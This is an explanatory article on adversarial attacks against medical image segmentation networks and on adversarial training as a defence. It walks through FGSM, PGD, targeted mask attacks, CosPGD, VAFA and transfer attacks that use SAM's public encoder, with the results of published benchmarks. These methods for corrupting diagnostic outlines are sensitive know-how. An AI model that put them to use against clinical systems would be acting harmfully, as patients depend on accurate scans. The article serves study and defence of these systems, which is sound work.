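# Adversarial attacks and adversarial training in medical image segmentation

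## What do segmentation models do, and what does it mean to attack one?

Medical image segmentation is the task of marking which parts of a scan are, for example, liver, tumour, pancreas or background. The standard tools are neural networks. Their outlines are used in diagnosis, treatment planning, surgery and monitoring tumour growth, according to *Automated Design of Deep Learning Methods for Biomedical Image Segmentation* (Isensee, Jaeger and colleagues, 2019). An adversarial attack is a small, calculated change to a scan, often too slight for a person to notice, that makes such a network produce a wrong outline. Of the many defences, adversarial training has received the most attention, according to *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2024). In this method, developers train the network on attacked images and recalculate the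 attacks as the network changes. Researchers developed both the attacks and the defence on photographs and handwritten digits before anyone tried them on medical scans.

### CT volumes and Hounsfield units

A computed tomography (CT) scanner rotates an X-ray source and a detector around the patient and measures how much radiation gets through along each path. Software turns the measurements into a stack of cross-sectional slices called a CT volume. The volume is a three-dimensional grid of voxels, the counterpart of pixels. *Volumetric Medical Image Segmentation* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) uses datasets including the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) pancreas dataset, in which each slice has 512 × 512 voxels and each scan has 181 to 466 slices. Each scan therefore has between 47 and 122 million voxels, each a millimetre or less across.

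Every voxel holds one number, in Hounsfield units (HU). The number is a rescaled attenuation coefficient μ, which measures how strongly a material weakens an X-ray beam. The scale has two fixed points, water at 0 and air at −1000:

$$HU = 1000 \times \frac{\mu - \mu_{water}}{\mu_{water} - \mu_{air}}$$

A CT value therefore has a physical meaning that a grey level in a photograph lacks. Radiopaedia's *hounsfield unit* entry lists very dense bone at about 2,000 HU and metals above 3,000 HU. According to the same entry, CT files generally use 12 bits per voxel, enough for values from −1,024 to 3,071. Soft organs take up very little of this range. The University of Vermont's *Hounsfield Units* lists soft tissue and blood between about +25 and +60 HU.

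Because of this, developers usually clip extreme values before giving a scan to a model. Li and colleagues set every value below −100 HU to −100 and every value above 240 HU to 240, which leaves a window 340 HU wide. Isensee and colleagues built nnU-Net, a widely used segmentation framework, to configure itself for each new dataset. It clips CT values at the 0.5th and 99.5th percentiles of the intensities inside that dataset's labelled structures.

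### How a network labels a scan

Most segmentation models descend from U-Net, which Ronneberger, Fischer and Brox (2015) introduced for microscope images. It has two halves, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder applies convolutions, small filters that compute a weighted sum over each neighbourhood of the image. It then keeps only the largest value in each 2 × 2 block, which halves the resolution. After several rounds, each remaining number summarises a large region, but some detail about exact position is lost. The decoder restores the resolution step by step. At each step, a shortcut carries over the sharper features from the matching level of the encoder, so the decoder can combine wide context with precise position. The last layer scores each class at every pixel, and the pixel is labelled with the highest-scoring class. Three-dimensional versions use cubic filters and blocks, and label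 voxels instead of pixels.

Training adjusts the network's parameters, written Θ, to reduce a loss. A common choice is the cross-entropy

$$\mathcal{L}(X;\Theta) = -\sum_i \log p_i$$

where X is the scan and $p_i$ is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label of voxel i. The sum runs over all voxels, and a confident mistake at any of them makes it large. An algorithm called backpropagation computes the gradient, that is, how much the loss would rise or fall with a small change in each parameter, and the training program moves every parameter a little way in the direction that lowers it.

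The U-Net design has remained in use. Isensee and colleagues found that the top 15 entries in a 2019 kidney tumour competition were all derived from the 3D U-Net. Heras Rivera et al. (2025), in *Clinically-Informed Preprocessing Improves Stroke Segmentation in Low-Resource Settings*, still described U-Net-based networks as the state of the art. *DEX* (2026), a study of energy-efficient inference, trained its residual U-Net with the second version of nnU-Net. A change of architecture has therefore not made older attack experiments on networks of this type irrelevant.

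A 3D network cannot process a whole abdominal scan at once, because the intermediate results don't fit in the graphics processor's memory. Developers instead train it on small blocks, and at test time they slide a window of the same size across the scan. Li and colleagues used blocks of 64 × 64 × 64 voxels, each with as many voxels as a single 512 × 512 slice. Their system finds the rough position of the pancreas in a coarse stage, then refines the outline in a fine stage. In the coarse stage, the number of window positions along each axis is the number of whole blocks that fit, plus six. A 512 × 512 × 300 scan therefore needs 14 × 14 × 10 = 1,960 overlapping blocks. Where blocks overlap, the program averages their scores.

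Overlapping the windows takes more time but improves accuracy, because predictions get worse towards the border of a window, where the network has less surrounding tissue to use. nnU-Net moves its window by half the window's size at a time and gives more weight to voxels near the centre. *nnU-Net* (2018), the framework's first description, also ran mirrored copies of each window, so that up to 64 predictions went into one voxel's label. *Improving the U-Net Configuration for Automated Delineation of Head and Neck Cancer* (2025) used weights that fall from 1 at the centre to 0.1 at the edges, and reported a slight improvement over equal weighting. *DEX* turned the overlap off, so that each output came from exactly one window.

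Overlapping windows complicate an attack because a change to one voxel affects every window that contains it, and may mislead the network in one window but not in another. Li and colleagues dealt with this by computing gradients for each window and averaging them, as they did with the scores.

### Why the pancreas is hard, and how the Dice score counts errors

The pancreas fills a small part of an abdominal scan, and its texture, position, shape and size vary widely between patients. Cysts can change its appearance further. Khosravan, Mortazi and colleagues (2019) also note in *PAN* that it has low contrast with neighbouring tissue, which one would expect of organs that share a band about 35 HU wide. Li and colleagues report that an experienced abdominal radiologist needs about 20 minutes to outline a pancreas.

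The usual measure of success is the Dice score. If P is the set of voxels that the model labels as pancreas and Y is the set that the expert labelled, then

$$Dice = \frac{2\,|P \cap Y|}{|P| + |Y|}$$

The Dice score is 1 (or 100%) for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. Suppose the true pancreas has 1,000 voxels, and the model marks 900, of which 800 are correct. The Dice score is 2 × 800 / (1,000 + 900) = 0.84. The model has missed 200 voxels and wrongly added 100, so 300 labels are wrong.

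If the model makes the same 300 errors on an organ of 100,000 voxels, marking 99,900 voxels of which 99,800 are right, it scores 199,600 / 199,900 = 0.998. The score equals 1 − (number of wrong voxels) / (|P| + |Y|), so the same number of errors lowers the score far more for a small organ. Correct background voxels do not enter the formula, so a model that labels an entire scan as background scores 0 for the pancreas, although nearly all of its labels are correct.

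When an attack lowers Dice by the same amount on the pancreas and the liver, the amounts of mislabelled tissue are very different. Scores also vary between patients even without an attack. On the NIH scans, which show healthy organs, the two-stage model of Li and colleagues ranged from 69.62% to 91.45%.

The Dice score is poorly suited to training because it is calculated from predicted labels, so it usually doesn't change when a probability shifts slightly. Developers instead use a smooth version that replaces those labels with probabilities, and often add it to the cross-entropy loss, as in nnU-Net. An attacker can use either loss to design an attack.

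### Perturbations and budgets

In training, the scan stays fixed and the parameters change so that the loss falls. An attacker does the opposite, keeping the parameters fixed and changing the scan so that the loss rises. The change is the adversarial perturbation, r, and the attacker's problem is

$$\max_{\|r\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}(X + r;\Theta)$$

The condition under the "max" limits the change in each voxel to at most ε, the perturbation budget. It doesn't limit how many voxels change, so an attack may alter all of the millions of voxels in a scan. Dong and colleagues point out that the same formula works for other imaging tasks with a different loss. A classifier gives one answer per image, but in segmentation the loss adds up errors over all voxels, so an attack can target many labels at once.

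Papers often state ε as a fraction of the intensity range, so its physical size depends on that range. Li and colleagues set ε to 3% of their 340 HU window, or 10.2 HU, whereas 3% of the full 12-bit range would be about 123 HU. A shift of 10.2 HU is small on a screen that shows the whole window, and Li and colleagues describe their perturbations as effectively imperceptible. But it covers nearly a third of the band that holds soft tissue and blood. Because the attack can raise one voxel and lower its neighbour, it can change the difference between them by up to 20.4 HU.

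### FGSM and PGD

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the simplest way to find a perturbation, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Backpropagation can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the scan as easily as with respect to the parameters. The result is one number per voxel, positive if brightening that voxel would raise the loss and negative if darkening it would. FGSM keeps only the sign and moves every voxel by the full budget:

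$$X^{adv} = X + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_X \mathcal{L}(X;\Theta))$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$X^{t+1} = \Pi\left(X^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_X \mathcal{L}(X^t;\Theta))\right)$$

Here Π denotes projection, which returns any voxel that has moved further than ε from its original value to that limit. The iterative fast gradient sign method (I-FGSM) follows almost the same rule but starts from the unaltered scan, whereas PGD commonly starts from a random point within the budget.

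Four voxels with made-up gradients illustrate the difference. The budget is 10.2 HU and the PGD step is 3.4 HU, the step size Li and colleagues used for I-FGSM. PGD starts from the original scan to keep the comparison simple.

| Voxel | Original value (HU) | Gradient | After FGSM | After one PGD step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | +0.8 | 50.2 | 43.4 |
| B | 55 | −0.002 | 44.8 | 51.6 |
| C | 30 | −0.3 | 19.8 | 26.6 |
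| D | −60 | +0.05 | −49.8 | −56.6 |

Voxel B moves as far as voxel A, although its gradient is 400 times smaller, because both methods use only the gradient's sign. FGSM stops after one step. PGD computes a new gradient on the altered scan, and the sign at B may well have flipped, in which case the second step takes B back to 55. If the sign at A stays the same, A reaches 50.2 after three steps. A fourth step would take it to 53.6, but the projection returns it to 50.2.

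The gradient describes the loss only near the current scan. A single jump of 10.2 HU may overshoot the region where it is accurate, which is why the smaller steps usually do more damage. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that FGSM was designed to be fast rather than optimal, and that the iterative version had given better results. Withstanding FGSM is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than withstanding the iterative version.

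Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs, to explain why such small changes matter. If an attacker moves each of n inputs by ε in the direction of its weight, every contribution has the same sign, and the output shifts by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. The total shift therefore grows with n even though the limit on each input stays the same. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. For a sub-volume of 262,144 voxels and weights of equal size, the aligned change shifts the output 512 times as far as random noise typically would (the square root of n). This figure is only an illustration, because a real segmentation network is not linear and does not weigh all voxels equally. But Goodfellow and colleagues argued that common networks behave linearly enough for the same effect to occur. In support, they showed that FGSM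 made one network misclassify 89.4% of handwritten digits, though they allowed large changes to each pixel, up to a quarter of the full pixel range.

### What the attacker knows

Both methods use the gradient, and calculating it requires the model's parameters. If the attacker has them, the attack is called a white-box attack. An attacker without them can train or download a similar model, calculate the perturbation on that model, and use it on the target model. This is called a transfer attack, and it works because different models often fail on the same altered images.

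Transfer attacks are usually weaker than white-box attacks. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a defended classifier of small photographs that kept 46% accuracy under their strongest white-box attacks and 64% under transfer attacks. White-box attacks are therefore the more demanding test of a model, though transfer attacks are closer to what an outsider could do to a commercial product whose parameters are secret. Dong and colleagues consider attacks without access to the model the more significant threat to diagnostic systems in practice.

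### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Mądry and colleagues wrote the defence as a single formula, here in the notation for scans:

$$\min_{\Theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{X}\left[\max_{\|r\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}(X + r;\Theta)\right]$$

The inner part is the attacker's problem from before, which is to find, for each training scan, the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss the most. The outer part is ordinary training, except that it reduces the loss on those perturbed scans, averaged over scans (the symbol 𝔼). In practice, the program takes a batch of sub-volumes, runs a few PGD steps on them with the parameters frozen, updates the parameters using the perturbed sub-volumes, and repeats the process with the next batch. It has to recalculate the perturbations every time because one that fooled the network earlier in training may no longer do so after the parameters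 change. With five PGD steps, each update needs about six gradient computations, compared with one in ordinary training.

Adding random noise to the training images would take much less computation, and Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on the digits. Training with each pixel randomly shifted up or down by ε left the error rate under FGSM at 86.2%, hardly better than the undefended network's 89.4%. Training on FGSM perturbations lowered it to 17.9%. Random noise almost never points in the direction that causes the errors, so the network learns little from it.

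The formula offers a guarantee: if the loss is small for the worst perturbation in the permitted set, no perturbation in that set can fool the model. But PGD may not find the worst perturbation, because the inner problem has many local peaks and PGD may stop at a low one. Mądry and colleagues examined this by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five test images, and the final losses were tightly clustered. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would find much higher peaks, though isolated ones might exist. They studied small image classifiers, so their results don't establish whether the same is true of a 3D segmentation network. The guarantee also doesn't cover larger budgets or attacks whose changes exceed ε at some voxels, as those that alter an image's coarse and fine spatial components may do.

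### The other "adversarial training"

In medical imaging, "adversarial training" has a second, unrelated meaning, which comes from generative adversarial networks. Here the adversary is another neural network. For example, PAN, the pancreas model of Khosravan and colleagues, trains a segmentation model together with two other networks. One receives an outline of the pancreas on a single slice and learns to classify whether an expert or the model drew it. The other does the same with a two-dimensional projection of the whole organ. The segmentation model's loss falls when these networks cannot distinguish its output from an expert's, which pushes it towards outlines with a realistic shape. The two extra networks are used only during training.

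This is also a min-max game, which is why it shares the name, but it does not perturb the input scan. The method aims to produce better outlines on ordinary scans. In a comparison of its components, the Dice score rose from 57.7% for the segmentation model alone to 86.8% with every component added. Khosravan and colleagues tested no attacks, so their results do not show whether the method resists them.

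## How are medical segmentation models attacked, and how far does accuracy fall?

An attack on a segmentation model usually changes only some of the millions of labels the model assigns to a scan, so researchers have to decide what counts as success. Most report the fall in the Dice score. Some add the Hausdorff distance, which measures how far the predicted boundary lies from the true one at its worst point, or at the 95th percentile so that one stray voxel does not determine the result. Neither number is much use if the attacker wants a particular false outline, such as a tumour drawn at half its size. A better measure in that case is how closely the output matches the attacker's outline.

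### Early attacks on brain MRI

Paschali, Conjeti and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizability vs. Robustness*, ran what they believed to be the first adversarial tests on medical images. They trained three networks to segment the whole brain in MRI scans: SegNet, which has no shortcuts between its layers; U-Net, which has long ones; and DenseNet, which has both long and short ones. They tested on about a fifth of the dataset's 27 scans, so the results rest on only five or six.

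Dense Adversarial Generation (DAG) starts from a false label map. It computes a gradient that, at each pixel that isn't background, lowers the network's score for the correct class and raises its score for the false one. It then adds the result to the image and repeats. Paschali and colleagues used three kinds of false map. One labelled the whole scan as background, another reassigned a small share of random pixels to a random class, and the third enlarged a single brain structure and left the others unchanged.

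They calculated the perturbations on separately trained networks, so these were transfer attacks. For comparison, they added Rician noise, the kind found in MRI, in amounts that changed the images as much as the attacks did, as measured by a standard index of visual similarity. The last column shows the average over all the attacks.

| Network | Clean Dice | With noise | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
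| SegNet | 0.842 | 0.595 | 0.470 |
| U-Net | 0.862 | 0.759 | 0.453 |
| DenseNet | 0.861 | 0.848 | 0.667 |

U-Net and DenseNet scored almost the same on clean scans but 0.21 apart under attack, so clean accuracy was a poor guide to robustness. The comparison with noise only partly supports Paschali and colleagues' view that adversarial perturbations are not just another kind of noise. DenseNet's score barely changed with noise but fell by 0.19 under attack, which fits that view. SegNet, however, lost 0.25 to noise alone, about two-thirds of what it lost to the attacks, so much of its weakness may be to disturbances of any kind.

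The damage also depended heavily on the false label map the attack was aiming for. With perturbations calculated on a U-Net, SegNet's Dice score was 0.272 when the map was all background and 0.702 when it enlarged one structure. A map with one enlarged structure is still mostly correct, so a network that reproduced it perfectly would keep a high Dice score, and the 0.702 doesn't mean that the attack failed.

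These perturbations were larger than those in many later experiments, which allow no pixel to change by more than 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. Paschali and colleagues report mean squared differences of 0.002 to 0.004 between original and attacked images, a typical change of about 0.045 to 0.063 per pixel.

### Steering the output towards a chosen shape

Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve argued in *Impact of Adversarial Examples on Deep Learning Models for Biomedical Image Segmentation* (2019) that DAG produces outlines so implausible that a clinician would notice the tampering. Their Adaptive Segmentation Mask Attack pushes the model towards a mask the attacker chooses in advance, such as the outline of another patient's lesion.

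The attack runs the model on the current image and compares each predicted label with the chosen mask. It then picks out the pixels where the two disagree, and calculates how to change the image so that the wanted class scores higher at those pixels:

$$P_n = \sum_{c} \nabla_X \left( g(X_n)_c \odot \mathbb{1}[Y^A = c] \odot \mathbb{1}[\hat{Y}_n \neq c] \right)$$

Here $g(X_n)_c$ is the score map for class c, $Y^A$ is the chosen mask and $\hat{Y}_n$ is the current prediction. Each bracket is 1 at pixels where its condition holds and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies the maps pixel by pixel. The attack adds a multiple of $P_n$ to the image and repeats the process.

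Suppose an image has 100 × 100 pixels, the model marks a region of 1,000 pixels, and the attacker wants it to mark a different region of 1,000 pixels that overlaps the first by 400. The prediction differs from the attacker's target at 1,200 pixels, and only these contribute to the first step. Without the selection, all 10,000 pixels would contribute at every step, including 8,400 background pixels that already have the label the attacker wants.

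As the prediction approaches the mask, fewer pixels contribute and the steps shrink, so the attack may stall. Ozbulak and colleagues therefore increased the multiplier as the overlap grew. They measured overlap by intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels in both regions divided by the number in either. An IoU of 0.97 corresponds to a Dice score of about 0.98, and an IoU of 0.89 to about 0.94.

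The attack was tested on two U-Nets, one trained to find the optic disc in photographs of the retina and the other to outline skin lesions. In 1,000 attacks, each target mask was drawn at random from those of other images in the same dataset. Without pixel selection, the output overlapped the target mask by 47% on the retina images and 43% on the skin images. Pixel selection, which ignores pixels that already have the label the attacker wants, raised this to 94% and 89%. The growing multiplier added another three points on the retina images and nothing on the skin images. Pixel accuracy would have hidden the improvement from pixel selection, because it was already 94% and 88% without it. Most of each image is background in both its own mask and the target mask.

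Ozbulak and colleagues describe the changes as mostly invisible, but their method keeps the total change small without limiting the change to any single pixel. On a scale from 0 to 1, the largest change to a single pixel averaged 0.17 on the retina images and 0.16 on the skin images, more than five times the usual limit of 0.031. The experiment used flat colour photographs with one structure to find. It didn't test CT volumes, where a false outline would also have to look plausible from slice to slice.

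### How CosPGD weights the voxels

An attacker who only wants as many errors as possible can also waste effort. The cross-entropy loss has no upper limit, so plain PGD can keep raising it at voxels the model already gets wrong, without flipping any more labels. An earlier attack, SegPGD, addressed this by giving one weight to correct pixels and another to incorrect ones. A pixel's weight therefore jumps when its label flips, and it doesn't depend on how close the pixel was to flipping.

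Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper (2023), in *CosPGD*, replaced the jump with a smooth weight. They treat the model's probabilities at a pixel as a vector $p_i$, treat the true label as a vector $y_i$ with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and take the cosine of the angle between them:

$$w_i = \frac{p_i \cdot y_i}{\|p_i\|\,\|y_i\|}$$

Each pixel's loss is multiplied by a weight $w_i$ before the losses are summed. The weight is close to 1 where the model is confidently right and close to 0 where it is confidently wrong.

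With two classes, such as pancreas and background, the gradient of a voxel's cross-entropy with respect to the score of the correct class has size 1 − p, where p is the predicted probability of the correct class. In plain PGD, this is the voxel's influence on the attack. CosPGD multiplies the voxel's loss by a weight w, so the influence becomes w(1 − p) if w is held fixed within a step.

| Probability of the correct label | Weight | Pull in PGD | Pull in CosPGD |
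|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

PGD gives the most influence to voxels that are already badly misclassified, where the attack has nothing left to gain. CosPGD shifts that influence to voxels where the model is undecided. A targeted version, which pushes predictions toward a chosen output, reverses the weights so that pixels already close to the target count least. Agnihotri and colleagues report that CosPGD clearly outperforms SegPGD on segmentation. It also works on tasks such as estimating motion between video frames, where predictions are not simply right or wrong.

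### Six networks under white-box attack

Malik, Saeed and colleagues (2024) made the widest comparison of attacks on 3D medical models in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Volumetric Medical Segmentation Models*. They trained six networks from scratch on each of four datasets. U-Net and SegResNet are convolutional. UNETR and SwinUNETR combine convolutional layers with transformers, which relate distant parts of a scan to one another directly. UMamba-B and UMamba-E combine convolutions with Mamba, a newer design that also captures long-range relations but requires computation that grows only in proportion to the size of the input.

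FGSM, PGD and CosPGD could change each voxel by at most 8/255, or 3.1% of the intensity range, and the iterative attacks took 20 steps. On the 340 HU window that Li and colleagues used for the pancreas, this limit would be 10.7 HU. The benchmark also includes the volumetric adversarial frequency attack (VAFA), which rounds off the coarse and fine components of small blocks of the scan and uses the model's gradient to choose how strongly to round each one. VAFA limits the rounding but not the change in a single voxel, so its results and those of the other attacks were not obtained under the same limit.

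Malik and colleagues call their main measure an attack success rate, but it is the mean fall in Dice. These are the falls in percentage points, averaged over the six networks:

| Dataset | Gaussian noise | FGSM | PGD | CosPGD | VAFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTCV (abdominal CT, 30 scans) | 0.7 | 21.9 | 41.3 | 41.3 | 56.2 |
| AbdomenCT-1K (abdominal CT, 1,112 scans) | 1.3 | 28.0 | 47.9 | 47.1 | 58.7 |
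| Hecktor (head and neck tumours, CT and PET, 524 patients) | 2.3 | 26.8 | 38.9 | 38.8 | 26.7 |
| ACDC (heart MRI, 150 scans) | 1.3 | 28.2 | 61.5 | 60.7 | 33.0 |

On BTCV, where the models label 13 organs including the pancreas, the average clean Dice was about 77%. PGD reduced it by more than half, while Gaussian noise lowered it by less than a point. Even FGSM, which takes a single step, lowered Dice by over 20 points on every dataset.

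VAFA did the most damage on the two abdominal CT datasets, but much less than PGD on the other two. Even on BTCV, one of the abdominal datasets, the ranking depends on the measure. PGD moved the predicted boundaries further there, raising the 95th-percentile Hausdorff distance by an average of 74.8, compared with 64.8 for VAFA.

CosPGD did no better than PGD on any of the four datasets, probably because of the loss Malik and colleagues used. They optimized every attack to lower the Dice score directly, and a Dice-based loss stops rising at a voxel once the model is confidently wrong there. CosPGD's weights are meant to keep an attack from focusing on voxels that are already wrong, so they have little to correct. This explanation is an inference, which rerunning the attacks with cross-entropy loss could check.

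### Which architecture is the most vulnerable

The white-box results don't support the claim in the benchmark's abstract that the Mamba networks are the most vulnerable. The second column of the table below gives the fall in Dice, averaged over the four attacks and four datasets. The last column gives the average fall on BTCV under transfer attacks, using VAFA perturbations generated on each of the other five networks.

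| Network | White-box average | BTCV, clean → PGD | Hecktor, clean → PGD | VAFA transfer on BTCV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SegResNet | 47.0 | 80.8 → 20.1 | 74.7 → 33.0 | 44.8 |
| UMamba-B | 43.8 | 78.4 → 30.1 | 73.5 → 34.3 | 47.9 |
| U-Net | 42.5 | 75.7 → 32.1 | 73.9 → 34.1 | 38.7 |
| UMamba-E | 42.4 | 77.1 → 29.5 | 72.2 → 34.3 | 55.2 |
| SwinUNETR | 36.5 | 78.1 → 54.1 | 71.6 → 34.1 | 32.8 |
| UNETR | 34.2 | 72.5 → 48.0 | 72.4 → 34.9 | 25.5 |

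In the white-box tests, the convolutional SegResNet did worst, and the two convolutional networks together lost slightly more than the two Mamba networks (44.8 points against 43.1). In the transfer tests on BTCV, the Mamba networks lost the most. The abstract's ranking therefore fits transfer attacks, but in the body of the paper Malik and colleagues describe the convolutional networks as the least robust under white-box attack. UNETR did best in both kinds of test.

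A fall in points can also mislead, because a network that starts lower has fewer points to lose. On Hecktor, PGD left all six networks between 33% and 35%, so the differences in how far they fell almost entirely reflect their starting scores. A model that missed every tumour would also score about 33% if the average covered background and two kinds of tumour, although Malik and colleagues don't say whether they count background. On ACDC, all the networks finished between 20% and 25%. The transformers therefore have a real advantage under PGD only on the two abdominal CT sets, where they kept far more of their accuracy than the other networks.

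PGD may have been a poor attack on UNETR and SwinUNETR. On BTCV, UNETR lost 24.5 points under PGD, barely more than the 21.6 it lost under FGSM, which takes only one step, whereas SegResNet lost 20.9 under FGSM and 60.7 under PGD. Under VAFA, UNETR lost 45.9 points and SwinUNETR lost 53.8, so both could fail badly. PGD may have stopped at a low peak of the loss, in which case more steps or several random starting points would show larger falls. Daza, Pérez and Arbeláez (2021), in *Towards Robust General Medical Image Segmentation*, had already adapted a stronger set of attacks called AutoAttack to 3D scans and concluded that earlier work had probably underestimated how vulnerable medical models are.

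### Attacks calculated on another network

Malik and colleagues then used each network in turn as the attacker's stand-in and tested the perturbations made with it on the other five. The next table gives the results with U-Net as the stand-in. In each cell, the first number is the fall in Dice on U-Net, and the second is the average fall on the other networks.

| Attack | BTCV | AbdomenCT-1K | Hecktor | ACDC |
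|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 26.2 / 3.4 | 29.9 / 6.4 | 30.1 / 12.7 | 30.0 / 3.7 |
| PGD | 43.7 / 1.3 | 47.7 / 2.9 | 39.8 / 5.7 | 64.1 / 2.0 |
| CosPGD | 43.2 / 1.3 | 46.0 / 2.8 | 39.7 / 4.8 | 62.9 / 2.0 |
| VAFA | 56.2 / 43.4 | 55.9 / 49.1 | 29.6 / 8.4 | 35.7 / 23.3 |

On BTCV, a PGD perturbation that lowered the U-Net's accuracy by 43.7 points lowered that of the other networks by only 1.3, hardly more than Gaussian noise did. FGSM perturbations transferred better on every dataset, although they are weaker against the network they were designed for. Malik and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. With each extra step, PGD fits the perturbation more closely to details of one network that other networks don't share.

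PGD attacks did transfer between networks on the Hecktor tumours. Perturbations made on SwinUNETR lowered the other networks' scores by 15.9 points on average, and those made on UMamba-B lowered SegResNet's by 25.1. VAFA attacks also transferred best from SwinUNETR on both abdominal datasets, with average falls of 47.7 points on BTCV and 50.2 on AbdomenCT-1K. Malik and colleagues suggest that SwinUNETR's mix of convolutional and transformer layers helps its perturbations transfer to both kinds of network.

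On organ segmentation, an attacker without access to the model would do little damage by running PGD on a different network they had trained, but with VAFA they would do nearly as much damage as someone with full access.

### Does VAFA mislead the networks or degrade the scan?

Malik and colleagues suggest that the attack may work almost equally well on every network because changes to coarse and fine components affect general image features that all the networks rely on, but they didn't test this. A simpler explanation is that rounding discards enough information to make any network do badly, in which case the gradient that guided the rounding may have contributed little.

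Their own results are mixed on whether the source of the gradient matters. On the heart scans, VAFA lowered the U-Net's score by 35.7 points when it used the U-Net's own gradient, and by 30.5 to 34.1 when it used another network's. The source of the gradient hardly mattered for the U-Net, as one would expect if the damage lay in the image itself. On the same scans, however, SegResNet lost 35.2 points when VAFA used SegResNet's gradient and only 14.1 to 19.5 when it used another network's. On Hecktor, perturbations made with the U-Net's gradient lowered the U-Net's score by 29.6 points and the other networks' scores by 8.4. The gradient clearly contributed in both of these cases.

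The effect of rounding strength varies by dataset. The BTCV figures come from a rounding limit of 30. With a limit of 20, the U-Net's perturbations lowered the other networks' scores by about 11 points instead of 43, while on AbdomenCT-1K the lower limit made almost no difference.

Malik and colleagues also split the perturbations into frequency bands and applied one band at a time. Nearly all of VAFA's effect came from the lowest frequencies, which are the broad changes in brightness across a region. This suggests that VAFA doesn't work by blurring away fine detail. It could still work by reducing image quality in general, because rounding can distort broad brightness as well as texture.

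A direct test would fill the table of rounding strengths with random values, up to the same limit, instead of using the gradient, and measure the Dice score of all six networks on the same scans. If random tables lowered the Dice score about as much as the optimised ones, the networks would be failing because the scans are degraded, and training on degraded scans would be the natural remedy. If random tables lowered it by only a few points, VAFA would have found a weakness that the networks share. A stricter test would optimise the table to lower the model's loss, within the same limit, and then check whether the scans remain usable. The benchmark includes neither test. Its Gaussian noise is no substitute, because it adds mostly fine grain and leaves the broad brightness of each region almost unchanged.

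### A large pretrained model

Malik and colleagues also tried the perturbations on SAM-Med3D, a general 3D model trained on a large collection of medical scans. They conclude that training on this scale makes a model more robust. With PGD perturbations from the U-Net, SAM-Med3D scored 73.2% on BTCV, 77.2% on AbdomenCT-1K and 60.4% on ACDC. With VAFA perturbations, it scored 66.3%, 69.8% and 47.0%.

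SAM-Med3D's clean scores do not appear alongside these results, but PGD perturbations generated on the U-Net barely affected the other networks on those datasets, so its PGD scores can serve as a rough substitute. By that measure, VAFA lowered SAM-Med3D's score by about 7 points on each of the two abdominal sets and 13 on the heart scans. The smaller networks lost 43 and 49 points on the abdominal sets and 23 on the heart scans. On Hecktor, SAM-Med3D scored only about 36% under either attack.

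The size of SAM-Med3D's training set may be one reason its accuracy fell less. But SAM-Med3D also takes a prompt, such as a click on the organ, which helps it find the organ, and the six smaller networks had no such prompt. All of these perturbations came from unrelated networks, so the experiment doesn't show how SAM-Med3D would perform against an attacker who had its parameters or those of a closely related model.

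### Medical models built on Segment Anything

Many newer models are built on one that anyone can download. The Segment Anything Model (SAM), which Meta released in 2023, outlines objects in photographs in response to a prompt such as a point or a box. It has a large image encoder, which turns the picture into numerical features, and two small parts, one that processes the prompt and a decoder that draws the mask. Developers of specialised models often keep the image encoder, adjust it slightly to their own images and train a new decoder.

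The first attacks on SAM required the attacker to know what prompt the user would give. *Black-box Targeted Adversarial Attack on Segment Anything (SAM)* (2023) removed this requirement by attacking only the encoder. The attack alters an image until its features resemble those of a different image, so the mask is wrong wherever the user clicks.

Xia, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on SAM and Its Downstream Models*, asked whether SAM's public encoder is enough to attack a private model built on it. Their attacker has the image to be altered but doesn't know the private model's parameters, task or training data. The basic attack changes the image so that the public encoder's features move as far as possible from their original values. But fine-tuning has changed the private encoder, so its gradient points in a somewhat different direction from the public encoder's.

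They made two additions. First, they use 20,000 ordinary images to learn a single perturbation that disturbs the public encoder on most inputs, and they start every attack from it. Second, during the attack, they add random noise to the contributions of the encoder's intermediate layers. The noise imitates the unknown effects of fine-tuning, so a perturbation that works despite it is more likely to work on the private model. Each attack takes ten steps and has a budget of 10, evidently on a scale from 0 to 255, which would be about 4% of the range.

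One of the models Xia and colleagues attacked was a medical version of SAM that segments 13 organs in abdominal CT. Its mean Dice was 81.9% on clean images. Iterative FGSM with momentum, computed on the public encoder, lowered it to 40.8%, and the best earlier transfer method lowered it to 25.7%. Their full method lowered it to 5.2%, or to 3.5% when combined with one of the older methods. Most of the gain came from the noise. Adding only the noise to the momentum attack lowered Dice to 6.3%, while adding only the learned starting point lowered it to 37.5%.

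These falls are far larger than the one or two points that other networks lost on BTCV to PGD perturbations from a U-Net, although the budgets are similar. Even the plain momentum attack lowered the medical SAM's accuracy by 41 points. The most plausible reason is that the medical SAM shares parameters with the public one. It was made by low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original parameters in place and learns a small correction to them. Malik and colleagues trained every network from scratch, so the U-Net and its targets had only their data in common. Most of what the medical SAM's attacker needed was already public, so keeping the CT data and the new decoder private gave the model very little protection.

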